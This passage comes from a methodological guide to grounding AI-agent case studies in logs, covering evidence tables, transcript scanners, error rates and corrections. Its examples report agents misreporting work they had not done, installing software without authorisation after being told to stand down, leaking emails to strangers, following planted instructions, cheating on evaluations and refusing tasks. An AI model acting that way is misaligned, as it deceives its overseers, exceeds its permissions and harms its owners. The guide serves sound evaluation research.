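| The test report covered every expected source file | 363 of 363 files appear in it | The tests ran all the code (they ran about 71% of the lines) |
| The reliability features improved accuracy in the pilot | None. 17 of 36 trials passed with them and 17 of 36 without | Claim rejected |
| Praxa improves safety or results for users | No controlled study | Not tested |

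The table keeps failed and untested claims, so readers can see what the author looked for and didn't find. For the invoice run, a row could contain the claim that the agent reported a comparison it had not made, link to the three tool calls and the final message, and exclude the interpretation that the agent meant to deceive.

Creadore also ties each result to a version of the software and does not count it as evidence for another. This matters for case studies too, because the harness may change during the study. An OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed the scheduled jobs in *Agents of Chaos*, so a log from 8 February is evidence about an earlier version of the harness.

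A well-designed table can still point to records that readers can't open. Creadore developed Praxa and ran its tests, and the raw transcripts are not public. The four approaches differ as much in this respect as in the precision of their links:

| Work | Smallest place a link reaches | How the version is fixed | What readers can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | One message | Older builds remain in the website's code history | Discord logs and session transcripts, partly redacted |
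| Cuadros and Maiga | A named log, or lines in a configuration file | No public version of the logs | Excerpts |
| Feng and colleagues | A range of lines | Commit identifiers | All the cited code |
| Creadore | A data file or a version of the code | Release tags and hashes | Summaries and public code |

### Choosing and preserving the link

Most claims about an agent's behaviour are best linked to a single message or tool call, shown within the surrounding log. If the link is to a whole session, readers have to search for the evidence, and a cropped excerpt omits the instructions and approvals that came before. Readers may also need sessions from outside the case, for example to judge whether Ash behaved unusually on 7 February. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), the dashboard of 707 file edits in *Agents of Chaos*, counts only 77 edits in the sessions behind the case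 studies.

The link should use an identifier that belongs to the message or tool call itself. If the invoice firm finds an error message that the harness left out and inserts it after line 2, a link to "line 4" will lead to the written reasoning instead of the deletion. An identifier attached to the deletion would still work.

A commit identifier specifies which version was cited, but readers may be unable to retrieve that version if the owner deletes the project. Authors should therefore keep a copy of everything they cite and link to a dated release, as Creadore does, instead of a page that may change. Creadore also publishes hashes of the raw results from the pilot, but without the files, readers cannot check whether the results support the claims.

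Readers expect words in quotation marks to be in the log exactly as quoted. The main text of *Ambient Persuasion* quotes the agent as saying "with your approval, I will proceed to install", but the agent wrote this in Spanish, as "Con su aprobación, procederé a instalar". The appendix gives both versions, but a reader who searched the log for the English would find nothing. One log excerpt also quotes the agent's statement that the skills "are the solution" and then adds the authors' comment that this contradicted the order to stand down. The comment is fair, but a reader could mistake it for part of the log. It would be safer to put the original words, the translation and the comment in separate columns.

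### What each type of claim needs

Even a precise link can lead to the wrong kind of evidence. The minimum depends on what the sentence claims.

| Type of claim | Minimum evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A record from a source that could observe the event, with its context | Relying on the agent's own report |
| Count | The items, the rule for counting them, and a baseline or total | Giving only the final number |
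| Duration | A named start and end, with times from the same clock | Timing a different pair of events |
| Order | Both events in one log, or in logs with matching clocks | Relying on a simplified summary |
| Absence | Where the author looked, what for, and why it would be there | Turning "we found none" into "there was none" |

The right source for a claim about an event depends on the claim's verb. The shell log is enough to show that the agent in Cincinnati attempted an administrator command, because running the command was the attempt. To show that the agent installed something, someone would also have to inspect the machine. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, Jarvis disclosed a fictional Social Security number in a chat, so the chat log is enough to show the disclosure.

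The same case shows the difficulty with counts. Jarvis gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of six emails, then a list of 18 conversations when asked to check for others. Shapira and colleagues describe the second list as everything that had arrived in a 12-hour period, and link the number to a message. The message can prove that Jarvis listed 18 conversations, but proving that there were no others would require checking the mailbox.

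Counts also need a clear unit. A summary of Praxa's pilot reported that the harness had rolled back its work three times. Creadore then found that the summary had kept only one record per task, and that all 36 trials together had 13 rollbacks. Missing results need a rule as well. Three trials in each group had no readable score, and the pass rate is 47% if they are counted as failures or 52% if they are left out.

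*Ambient Persuasion* gives one duration with the wrong end point. Its summary of findings says that the agent attempted an administrator command twelve minutes after receiving the thread. According to the shell log, the attempt came after ten minutes, and Cuadros intervened at twelve. *Agents of Chaos* gives better support for the length of the hour-long conversation between Ash and Flux. The bar at the top of the case links to the session in which the loop begins, and a phrase in the text links to the point where the agents stopped it, so a reader can compare the two times.

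Errors in the order of events can change the explanation. The main text of *Ambient Persuasion* condenses the six commands to five, places the failed login after the system-wide installation and attributes the failure to a missing program. But that installation supplied the program. In the shell log, the agent tries to log in, finds the program missing and then installs it. The log also weakens the claim that each step failed and so triggered the next. Three of the five transitions between commands follow a failure, but two follow a success, and some steps simply continued an installation that was working.

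A claim that something is absent is the hardest to link, because there is no entry to point to. The author has to link to the place they searched. Feng and colleagues do this well in their appendix. The dylan-heartbeat add-on writes a diary, and they found no code that feeds the diary back to the model. They list the lines they inspected and limit the finding to that inspection. In their main text, they go further and call it "a diary it never rereads". That may well be true, but their evidence shows only that they found no such code.

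Cuadros and Maiga base their claim that there was no installation policy on a review of all the configuration files. Those files are a sensible place to look, but a reader would need a list of them, with their dates, to repeat the search. Their claim that no comparable incident occurred in the previous two weeks needs even more evidence. The second agent's first review after the incident found the program installed for the whole machine but missed 107 new directories, so a routine review that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. A search of the shell log for every installation command in those two weeks would be much stronger evidence.

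### Checking the 107 components

In the first row of its table, *Ambient Persuasion* claims that the agent "installed 107 unauthorized software components". As evidence, it cites the installer's output and a listing of the skills folder, which contained 124 directories. The row does not explain how 124 directories support a count of 107.

The missing number is in a different appendix. Before the incident, the folder contained 17 directories, one for each of the lab's original skills. Afterwards it contained those 17 and 107 new ones. The names of the new directories fall into three groups: 47 start with "gws", 10 with "persona" and 50 with "recipe". The count can therefore be checked in two ways:

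- 124 − 17 = 107
- 47 + 10 + 50 = 107

The subtraction alone doesn't establish how many directories the installer added, because the total would still be 124 if it had deleted two of the original directories and added 109 new ones. The names rule this out, as long as none of the originals belonged to the three groups. The lab also confirmed three days later that all the original directories were intact.

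The registry of skills provides another check, but the directory listing is a better one. The registry is easy to misread. The installer overwrote the 17 entries that were there before the incident, so all 107 entries there afterwards are new, not just the difference of 90. The registry is also not fully independent of the installer's output, since the same program produced both.

The completed row might look like this:

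| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The command at minute 4 added 107 directories to the skills folder |
| Type of claim | Count, with one directory as the unit |
| Baseline | 17 directories before the incident |
| Main evidence | Listing of 124 directories: 17 original, 47 "gws", 10 "persona" and 50 "recipe" |
| Cross-check | The installer reported 107 skills, and the registry has 107 new entries |
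| Not covered | Whether anyone authorised the installation, and software outside this folder |

To check it, a reader would need:

- the names of the directories before the incident, and the date of that listing
- the names afterwards, with the time at which each directory was created
- the command and the installer's full output
- both versions of the registry

Nobody noticed the new directories until the review three days later, so the creation times are needed to show whether all 107 date from minute 4. Cuadros and Maiga publish the counts, the command and its result, but not the listings. Readers can check that the numbers are consistent, but have to take the lab's word that they are correct.

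The word "unauthorised" needs its own row because a directory listing cannot show who gave permission. The evidence would be the order to stand down and the complete chat from that order to the installation, so that readers could check for later approval and judge "Continué" for themselves.

The phrase "software components" is also too broad for the count. The evidence supports 107 new skill directories, but at minute 7 the agent installed another program for the whole machine, also without approval. That makes at least 108 unauthorised software components.

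## Searching long logs and counting what is found

An author can link a claim only to evidence that somebody has found. In the Cincinnati case, Cuadros noticed the installation while it was happening, but often nobody is watching and the log is too long to read afterwards. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. Authors therefore use scanners, which are programs or model prompts that search transcripts for a defined behaviour. Scanners miss cases and raise false alarms, so the number of transcripts they flag can differ from the number in which the behaviour occurred.

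### From a question to something countable

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps and illustrate them with a search for refusals, cases where a model declines to do its task. They had tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill explained the unexpectedly low scores.

| Step | In the refusal example |
|---|---|
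| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether anything made the scores invalid |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Put 1,247 complete transcripts from four models in one database |
| 3. Explore them | Read low-scoring runs, then search for telltale words |
| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals explain the failures |
| 5. Build a scanner | Have a model sort each transcript into one of four categories |
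| 6. Validate it | Compare the scanner's labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts |
| 7. Use the results | Count the refusals for each model |

The second step already affects what the search can find. Dubois and colleagues dropped incomplete runs, which makes sense for checking scores. In a search for accidents, dropping them could be a serious mistake, since a run may be incomplete because the agent broke something.

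In the third step, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but models refuse in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an earlier study of security tasks by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows that simple methods can still reveal a lot. It covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In those, 95% of B4's messages were refusals, which it typically entered into the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A keyword search found the sentence "I'm sorry, but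 I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of another model's. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused to attempt.

Other models gave up gradually. They stopped calling tools and wrote long messages explaining that the task was impossible, in wording too varied for a keyword search. To find these messages, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare each message with a list of statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". This was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts, which they had tried first. Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. Scanning all 6,390 transcripts at that price would have cost about £2,100 per statement, and the researchers scanned only a subset. They only spot-checked the results, so the scanner's error rate is unknown.

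These scans counted messages, but a case study usually needs the number of runs. In three models, between 20% and 60% of messages matched one of the statements about giving up. An average of 30% could mean that a model gives up partway through every run, or that it gives up immediately in a few runs and never in the others.

### Building the scanner

The refusal scanner has four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but then makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). Dubois and colleagues considered stopping the scan at the first refusal to save money, but decided against it because the scanner would then have misclassified agents that refuse and later comply.

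In early trials, the scanner model sometimes kept working on the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its role in the prompt. They also recommend having a scanner cite the messages that support its answer, because models sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. A person can then check those messages, and the checked citations can serve as evidence links.

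The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built scanners to find agents that had passed a test in a way its designers did not intend. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a definition that is too broad, such as "any internet search", and narrowing it after reading the flagged transcripts. Reviewers can easily remove false alarms at this stage, but they won't see cases that the first scan missed. CAISI also ran several scanner models on the same transcripts and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

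Scanners often need information that is not in the transcript. CAISI's scanner models had trouble working out whether the agent had succeeded, so the team gave them the result. Giving them the intended solution as well made them much more reliable at recognising unintended solutions. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms.

A scanner can also lack information that was in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues built theirs with the open-source tool documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. When the tool converts a transcript to text, it omits system messages by default, which often contain the agent's standing instructions. Anyone using it to search for disobedience has to include them.

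CAISI had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported, though it warns that the scanners may have missed others. The behaviour was so rare that reading a few transcripts at random would probably have missed it. CAISI found five cases in o4-mini's transcripts from one set of 498 coding tasks. A random sample of 50 of those transcripts would have missed all five 59% of the time.

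### Comparing the scanner with human readers

Validation means comparing a scanner's labels with those of people who have read the same transcripts. Four measures are common:

- **Recall**, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the scanner flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases.
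- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number, with 1 as a perfect score.

The refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether a transcript contained a refusal, and assigned 99.0% of transcripts to the correct one of the four categories. These results are excellent but do not quite apply to the finished scanner. After seeing the errors, Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, then tested the new version on the same labelled transcripts. They also name GPT-5 as the scanner model but attribute the F1 score to Claude Sonnet 4. They themselves advise validating a scanner again after changing its model.

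Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a scanner on held-out transcripts, which nobody used to write or improve it. Otherwise, the scanner's developer may have fitted the definition to quirks of the examples, and the score will be higher than it would be on new logs.

A single researcher labelled the refusals, which is reasonable because refusals are fairly objective. For a judgement such as whether a message is misleading, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers, ideally ones who have not seen the scanner's answers. Even careful readers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty and compared their list with those of another human team and two models.

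| Who made the list | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The table treats the list by Kirgis and colleagues as correct. If it used Amazon's list instead, the list by Kirgis and colleagues would be the one with 80% precision. The human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%, but two teams that each flagged about half the tasks at random would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (82 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.64. The two models agreed almost as often, on 80% of tasks, but their kappa is only 0.54 because both flagged about two thirds of the tasks, which would produce 56% agreement by chance.

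The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones, so they are useful for deciding what a person should read. Counting every task they flagged would have overstated the number of faulty tasks by a third or more.

### From flags to a rate

Suppose the invoice firm wants to know how often its agent claims to have made a comparison that it did not make. It builds a scanner and tests it on 200 labelled transcripts from last year, half of which contain a false claim. The scanner flags 80 of the 100 transcripts with a false claim and 3 of the 100 without, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 97%.

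The firm then scans this year's 1,000 transcripts, and the scanner flags 80. The flags include real cases (80% of however many exist) and false alarms (3% of all the other transcripts). If *p* is the true rate, then:

0.08 = 0.80*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*)

*p* = (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.065

The corrected rate is about 6.5%, or 65 transcripts. The expected numbers are:

| | False claim | No false claim | Total |
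|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 907 | 920 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The raw figure of 8% is close to the true rate, but only because the 13 missed cases offset some of the 28 false alarms. Since 35% of the flags are wrong, a researcher who picked a flagged transcript for a case study without reading it would have a 35% chance of accusing the agent of something it had not done.

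In the labelled set, 80 of the 83 flags were correct, a precision of 96%, so the firm could easily have expected far fewer false alarms this year. The scanner is exactly as good as before, but its precision on this year's logs is 65% because only 6.5% of the new transcripts contain a false claim, compared with half of the labelled ones. Researchers often balance a validation set in this way to get enough examples of a rare behaviour, but the precision they measure on it will be higher than it would be on ordinary logs.

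The corrected rate is also uncertain. With 3 false alarms in 100 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 0.6% to 8.5%. Using those two values in the formula gives corrected rates of 9.3% and zero, respectively. To narrow this range, the firm would need many more labelled transcripts without the behaviour. The calculation also assumes that the scanner works equally well on this year's logs, which may be wrong if the firm has changed the model or its instructions.

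If the firm has time, it is better to read all 80 flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. Suppose it confirms 52 of the flags and finds 3 more false claims in a sample of 200 from the 920 unflagged transcripts. Each sampled transcript stands for 4.6 unflagged ones, so the 3 represent about 14. The estimated total is 66, with a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 92. The estimate does not depend on last year's error rates, and a person has read every confirmed case.

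Weighting also affects recall. The readers found 55 false claims, of which the scanner had flagged 52, so the unweighted recall is 95%. Scaling up the unflagged cases raises the estimated total to 66 false claims and lowers recall to 79%.

### Relating the count to the outcome

Once a behaviour has a reliable count, an author can ask whether it affected the results. Kirgis and colleagues organise this kind of analysis around four principles:

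1. Decide what the analysis should test: whether a score reflects ability, whether the ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent acted safely.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything the question requires.
3. Write a rule for labelling the behaviour and check the labels against human readers.
4. Compare how common the behaviour is in successful and failed runs.

The first principle determines which errors matter most. In a search for deleted databases, a false alarm is easy to rule out by reading the transcript, so the scanner should mainly avoid misses. Estimating how a behaviour relates to success requires keeping both kinds of error low. As an example of the fourth principle, if agents that cheat nearly always fail anyway, cheating has not inflated the score. (Whether a behaviour caused success or failure is a separate question that usually needs an experiment.)

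Kirgis and colleagues applied the principles to 13 models on τ-Bench Airline. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse, since either pattern suggests a faulty task. They used these tasks to write the labelling rule, ran the two scanner models and then checked every task by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

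The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. When Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 tasks they judged faulty, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If each task counts equally, agents must have averaged 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always fail would roughly double the average, whether the tasks were faulty or just hard. The result therefore depends on the human judgement that the tasks were faulty, and Amazon's team agreed that 20 of the 25 were.

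The search was also one-sided, because the rule given to the scanner models applied only to failed runs. They could not find faults that let an agent pass when it should have failed. Correcting such faults would have lowered some scores.

A second scan measured how agents respond to pressure. In 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The precision and recall figures above are for the search for faulty tasks and do not measure the accuracy of this second scan.

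### Building categories from the logs

The scanners described so far look for behaviours that somebody has already thought of. Grounded theory, a method sociologists developed in the 1960s, starts from the material instead. Researchers label what they see, group the labels into categories, and keep revising the categories as they read more. They stop when new material no longer produces new categories.

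*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with language models. One model reads a transcript, labels each notable episode in two to five words, and records its position and a short quotation. A second model groups the labels from a batch of transcripts into categories. A third compares these with the existing list and adds, merges or splits categories. The process ends when the number of new categories stays below a set threshold for consecutive rounds, and a fourth model then writes an overall account. Every category remains linked to the episodes behind it, so a reader can check whether those episodes belong together.

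Lu and colleagues tested the method on more than 7,500 transcripts. For three benchmarks, they could compare the results with lists of failure types that experts had made from the same transcripts.

| Benchmark | Expert failure types recovered | Expert explanations of single failures matched |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 73.7% | 58.0% |
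| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 87.9% |

The automated lists also contained categories that the experts' lists did not, such as the agent announcing a change of plan but never carrying it out.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5 decided whether the lists matched, while its smaller relative GPT-5-mini had produced the categories. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of expert categories (for example, 75% of ALFWorld's 15 is 11.25), so readers cannot tell which categories the method missed. The stopping rule is weak too, because the model that maintains the list has instructions to merge a new category into an existing one whenever they are compatible. That would by itself make new categories rarer over time.

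Lu and colleagues also used the grounded theory categories to predict which runs would fail, and compared them with categories from a simpler prompt that showed a model some examples. On customer service tasks, the simpler prompt's categories predicted failure better with all four models they tried. On web browsing and coding tasks, the grounded theory categories did better in seven of eight comparisons. The additional work seems to help with some kinds of log but not all. Lu and colleagues say people should treat the categories as hypotheses to review. An author reporting how common a new category is should count it in transcripts that were not used to create it.

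### How much depends on the analyst

Two careful analysts can search the same logs and report different numbers because they chose different scanner models, definitions, units or statistics, and each choice can be defensible. An analyst who tries three models, two definitions, three units and two thresholds can produce 36 counts. If the report contains only the most interesting count, readers cannot know that the others existed.

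*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "garden of forking paths", a phrase from statistics. The tool, also called Transect, puts the definitions for a whole family of evaluations in one reusable file. It stores the scanner's settings and individual answers, and links each label to its place in the transcript. Analysts still have to make choices, but others can see those choices and try different ones.

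Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a single long run in which an agent wrote a machine learning paper. A scanner model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with one research activity. Only two were labelled "hypothesising", which suggests that the agent rarely came up with ideas. But because each output got only one label, the count would miss any hypothesising done in the middle of other work. Pilditch and colleagues give both explanations and treat the low count as weak evidence.

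They also counted tokens, using a second set of categories. Developing solutions took about 22,000 of 14.5 million tokens, while reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three quarters. This is consistent with the first count but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same scanner model read the same transcript both times.

The scanner labelled every output five times to test its consistency. All five labels agreed for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). Consistency is necessary for a trustworthy count, but a model can misapply a category in the same way five times. Transect even shows a warning when average agreement is above 95%. Measuring the scanner's accuracy would require comparing its labels with independent human labels, which Pilditch and colleagues did not do for this run. The scanner and the agent were also the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Dubois and colleagues warn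 that models sometimes favour their own outputs.

Repeated scans can also be misleading because many tools save money by storing a model's answers and returning them when somebody sends the same request again. A second scan may then agree perfectly with the first only because the model did not run again. Pilditch and colleagues advise starting each repeat with an empty cache.

Transect can also test whether a scanner relies on a category's name instead of its definition. It replaces names such as "hypothesising" with neutral codes, leaves the definitions unchanged and runs the scan again. If the labels change more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, the wording should be reviewed. The invoice firm could run this test on a category called "lying", since that word may lead a model to look for motives when the definition mentions only a false statement.

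### Choosing which cases to describe

After the count, an author still has to choose which cases to describe. Dubois and colleagues advise using examples to illustrate a finding and basing conclusions on the whole set. A striking example can mislead even if it is accurate. Suppose that in 50 of the firm's 52 confirmed cases, the deleted files really were duplicates, and in the other two the agent deleted an invoice the firm needed. A report that describes only those two cases would lead readers to believe that a false claim usually leads to the loss of a needed invoice, when that happened in about 4% of the confirmed cases and 0.2% of all runs.

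The scanner also affects which cases can be chosen. It probably finds blatant claims such as "compared the contents" more easily than vague ones such as "checked the files", so even a random sample of the flagged cases will make the agent's false claims look more explicit than they are.

Default settings can also select cases without the author noticing. If a task has several attempts and the user doesn't specify which to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one, or the earliest overall if none succeeded. Pilditch and colleagues document this default and recommend choosing explicitly when an analysis needs every attempt. Someone who accepted the default while looking for accidents could miss the attempts that went wrong.

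Random sampling is the simplest protection against biased selection. If 60 randomly chosen transcripts contain no false claim, the rate is probably below 5%. Hand-picked transcripts can't support that estimate, however many there are. Random samples often miss rare events, so a case study about a serious accident still needs a targeted search. The two methods work well together if the author says which one produced each case.

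The author should also report the search rule in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and preferably write it before seeing the results. METR's list of incidents has no such rule. For the invoice firm, it could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Logs searched | All 1,000 runs this year, including those that crashed |
| Scanner | Full prompt, model version and settings, with the results on held-out transcripts |
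| Other versions tried | Two earlier prompts, which flagged 140 and 65 transcripts |
| Flagged transcripts | 80, all read by two people, who confirmed 52 |
| Unflagged transcripts | 200 read at random, with 3 more cases found |
| Cases described | Both lost invoices, chosen for their severity, and five others drawn at random from the confirmed cases |

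## Checking a report against its logs and correcting it

An author can count carefully, link every claim and still publish a false sentence. Errors can enter when a draft passes between writers, when someone writes the summary before the analysis is finished, or when a correct figure is moved to another paragraph and given the wrong unit. Log-based proofreading means checking each factual statement in a report against the logs. *Agents of Chaos* is a useful example because it has two public versions that differ in ways that affect the findings. In the biggest change, the reported length of a loop between two agents changes from at least nine days to about one hour.

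### From a sentence to a correction

The February paper claimed that Ash and Flux exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Checking a claim like this takes six steps.

1. Split it into statements that can be true or false separately. Here there are at least three: both agents took part, the last message came at least nine days after the first, and the exchange used about 60,000 tokens.
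2. Have someone other than the author look for the record. Authors remember the events, so they easily read a vague message as confirmation. The checker should search the log before opening the author's evidence link, because a later message may contradict the linked one.
3. Grade the mismatch. A date that is off by a day usually matters less than a wrong account of who deleted a file.
4. Ask the author, who may have a record that the checker has not seen or may have meant something else.
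5. Correct every place where the claim recurs, including summaries, captions and web pages, and reconsider every conclusion that depends on it.
6. Date the change, and keep the old wording and the reason.

The checker should also list the statements that passed. Readers learn much more from "We checked 300 statements and corrected 15" than from a list of 15 corrections, because the corrections alone don't show how thorough the check was or how carefully the report was written.

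### The suggestions page

Bau Lab, the research group that hosts the study's website, has a public page for corrections that came out of log-based proofreading. Each suggestion has to cite evidence from the Discord or session logs, and gets one of three labels:

- "Factual flag" means that the logs contradict a claim in the paper.
- "Minor wording" means a small imprecision that leaves the meaning intact.
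- "Pending" means that an author has yet to confirm the suggestion.

A button opens a discussion on GitHub, which hosts the code. Co-authors and reviewers can comment there and vote with a thumbs up or down. This is more open than the usual practice of silently changing a web page, because readers can see an objection before the authors accept it, and the discussion can preserve the reasons on both sides.

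The first two labels describe how serious an error is and the third describes how far the discussion has got, so a serious error awaiting confirmation fits two of them. No label covers a claim that nobody can find a record for, which is different from a claim that the logs contradict. Voting is a reasonable way to choose between two wordings, but it can't establish how long a loop lasted.

An error can be hard to grade even when everyone agrees on what happened. Shapira and colleagues write in the February paper that Ash destroyed its own "mail server", when it had wiped the mail software on its own machine. Most readers would take the phrase to mean that the stored mail was gone, so "minor wording" would be the wrong label. An author could still defend the phrase, since the paper elsewhere uses "email server" for Hydroxide, a program that runs beside the agent and connects it to Proton.

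### Nine days or one hour

Case Study 4 tests whether a non-owner can trap agents in a loop. In the last of four attempts, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Shapira and colleagues give the length of the exchange in three places, and all three figures changed between the February paper and the web edition.

| Passage | February paper | Web edition |
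|---|---|---|
| Summary of the case | At least nine days and about 60,000 tokens "so far" | About one hour on 8 February, until the agents ended their own scheduled jobs |
| Account of the fourth attempt | At least nine days and about 60,000 tokens "at the time of writing" | About one hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped the jobs |
| Implications | Over a week, until the owner intervened | About one hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped the jobs |

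A careful reader could have spotted a contradiction in the February paper without any logs: the exchange is still going on in the first two passages, but the owner has already stopped it in the third. Checking the dates would not have helped, because nine days after 8 February is 17 February, which Shapira and colleagues give as the last day on the study's home page.

The change in who ended the exchange matters at least as much as the change in length. If agents keep talking for over a week until their owner steps in, a stranger can run up costs for as long as nobody is watching. If they stop on their own after an hour, the stranger has still used the owner's computing resources, but the risk is much smaller.

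The web edition gives no token count, so readers can't tell whether the authors removed the 60,000 figure because it was wrong or just dropped it along with the nine-day duration. 60,000 tokens is about 280 an hour over nine days, or 1,000 a minute over a single hour.

Shapira and colleagues do not explain the change in the web edition of the case, so comparing the two texts shows only that they differ. The newer figure is easier to check because it has evidence links.

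Some passages still depend on the old account. Shapira and colleagues write that Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages, and they count it among the permanent changes to the owner's server. If this was one of the jobs that the agents stopped, it was not permanent. Ash also left two endless shell scripts running after the second attempt, so the general point about permanent changes may still hold. They also write that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing. But in the first, Ash watched its files for about three minutes and then stopped, which they themselves call reasonable.

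The date of the OpenClaw upgrade that fixed the scheduled jobs is also unclear. The web edition gives 10 February, but the home page gives 8 February, the day of the loop. The loop relied on such jobs, so anyone repeating the test needs to know which version the agents were running.

### Getting a correction into every copy

According to the instructions by Shapira and colleagues, their script replaces the report page, its data and its images when it rebuilds the web report. The instructions don't list the home page or the dashboard of file edits, so somebody has to correct those by hand. The home page says the loop lasted one hour, but its title for the loop is "The Infinite Loop".

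The script also labels every rebuild with the same message, "Rebuild report from paper update". The website's code history therefore shows when the report changed but not why, and the history of the paper's own source is private. An author who wants to tell readers why has to do so elsewhere, such as in the discussion of a suggestion or in a note beside the corrected sentence.

Shapira and colleagues only partly corrected the references to Ash's "mail server". They changed the term to a local installation or a mail application in three passages of the web edition, but in a fourth the owner still reinstalls "the mail server". On the home page, they write in three places that Ash destroyed its mail server. They also quote a March news article from Northeastern University, according to which agents can be manipulated into "erasing entire email servers".

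Press reports are even harder to correct. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* gives the old figures for the loop, at least nine days and roughly 60,000 tokens. The article describes Ash's wipe accurately, including that the email stayed in the Proton inbox, but near the end it includes a question about who is responsible when an agent "nukes its owner's email server".

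The home page lists twelve articles, newsletters and broadcasts about the study, which the team could use to decide where to send corrections. The Decoder is not on the list, so writing to every outlet on it would still miss some copies. The suggested citation on the same page gives the paper's identifier but no version, so a later author who cites the study for the loop could mean either figure.

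### Other errors, by kind

Sorting errors by kind helps a checker decide what to look for. The examples below come from the two versions of *Agents of Chaos*, its home page and its dashboard. A reader can find most of these errors by comparing passages.

| Kind | Statement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Ten case studies follow | Eleven follow |
| Count | Ash appears in eight cases | The list leaves out Case 2, where Ash gave away a list of emails |
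| Unit | Agents wrote 707 files | A counter on the same page shows 707 edits |
| Unit | Jarvis listed 18 email conversations | The mailbox had conversations on eight subjects |
| Attribution | Ash followed its owner's instructions when it wiped its mail set-up | A researcher who was not the owner asked for the wipe |
| Attribution | Mira asked for help finding an error log | A researcher wrote those words to Quinn, in another case |
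| Omission | Ash followed instructions planted in a shared document | Ash refused roughly half the time |
| Omission | Mira adopted a safer policy | The authors found no saved policy in Mira's memory files |

A checker correcting the number of cases from ten to eleven shouldn't replace every "ten" in the report. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases, but they count ten vulnerabilities on the home page because one case is about agents helping each other. Sentences about vulnerabilities should therefore keep "ten".

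The text also doesn't settle how many email records Ash sent a researcher in Case 2. Shapira and colleagues write that there were 124, but in the conversation in their appendix, Ash describes the file first as the "last 100 emails" and then as all emails since 5 February. Someone has to open the file and count the rows. They should also check that 124 is not just the identifier of the last email, since the only unread email a few minutes earlier had the identifier 122.

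They write that Ash then returned the contents of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Ash's closing summary lists nine such emails but describes one as empty.

A unit error, such as reporting edits as files, can look harmless because the number itself is right. Bau Lab counts 707 edits on the dashboard, 71 of them to files called MEMORY.md. The dashboard covers three agents, so if each had one such file, the edits were to at most 639 different files. The actual number is probably much lower, because the agents also edited other files repeatedly.

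The 18 "conversations" in Jarvis's list are probably individual emails. The appendix shows seven emails in a single conversation about returning a pair of shoes. The mailbox contained fewer than nine conversations, so a reader who takes 18 as the number of conversations will overestimate how many the agent exposed.

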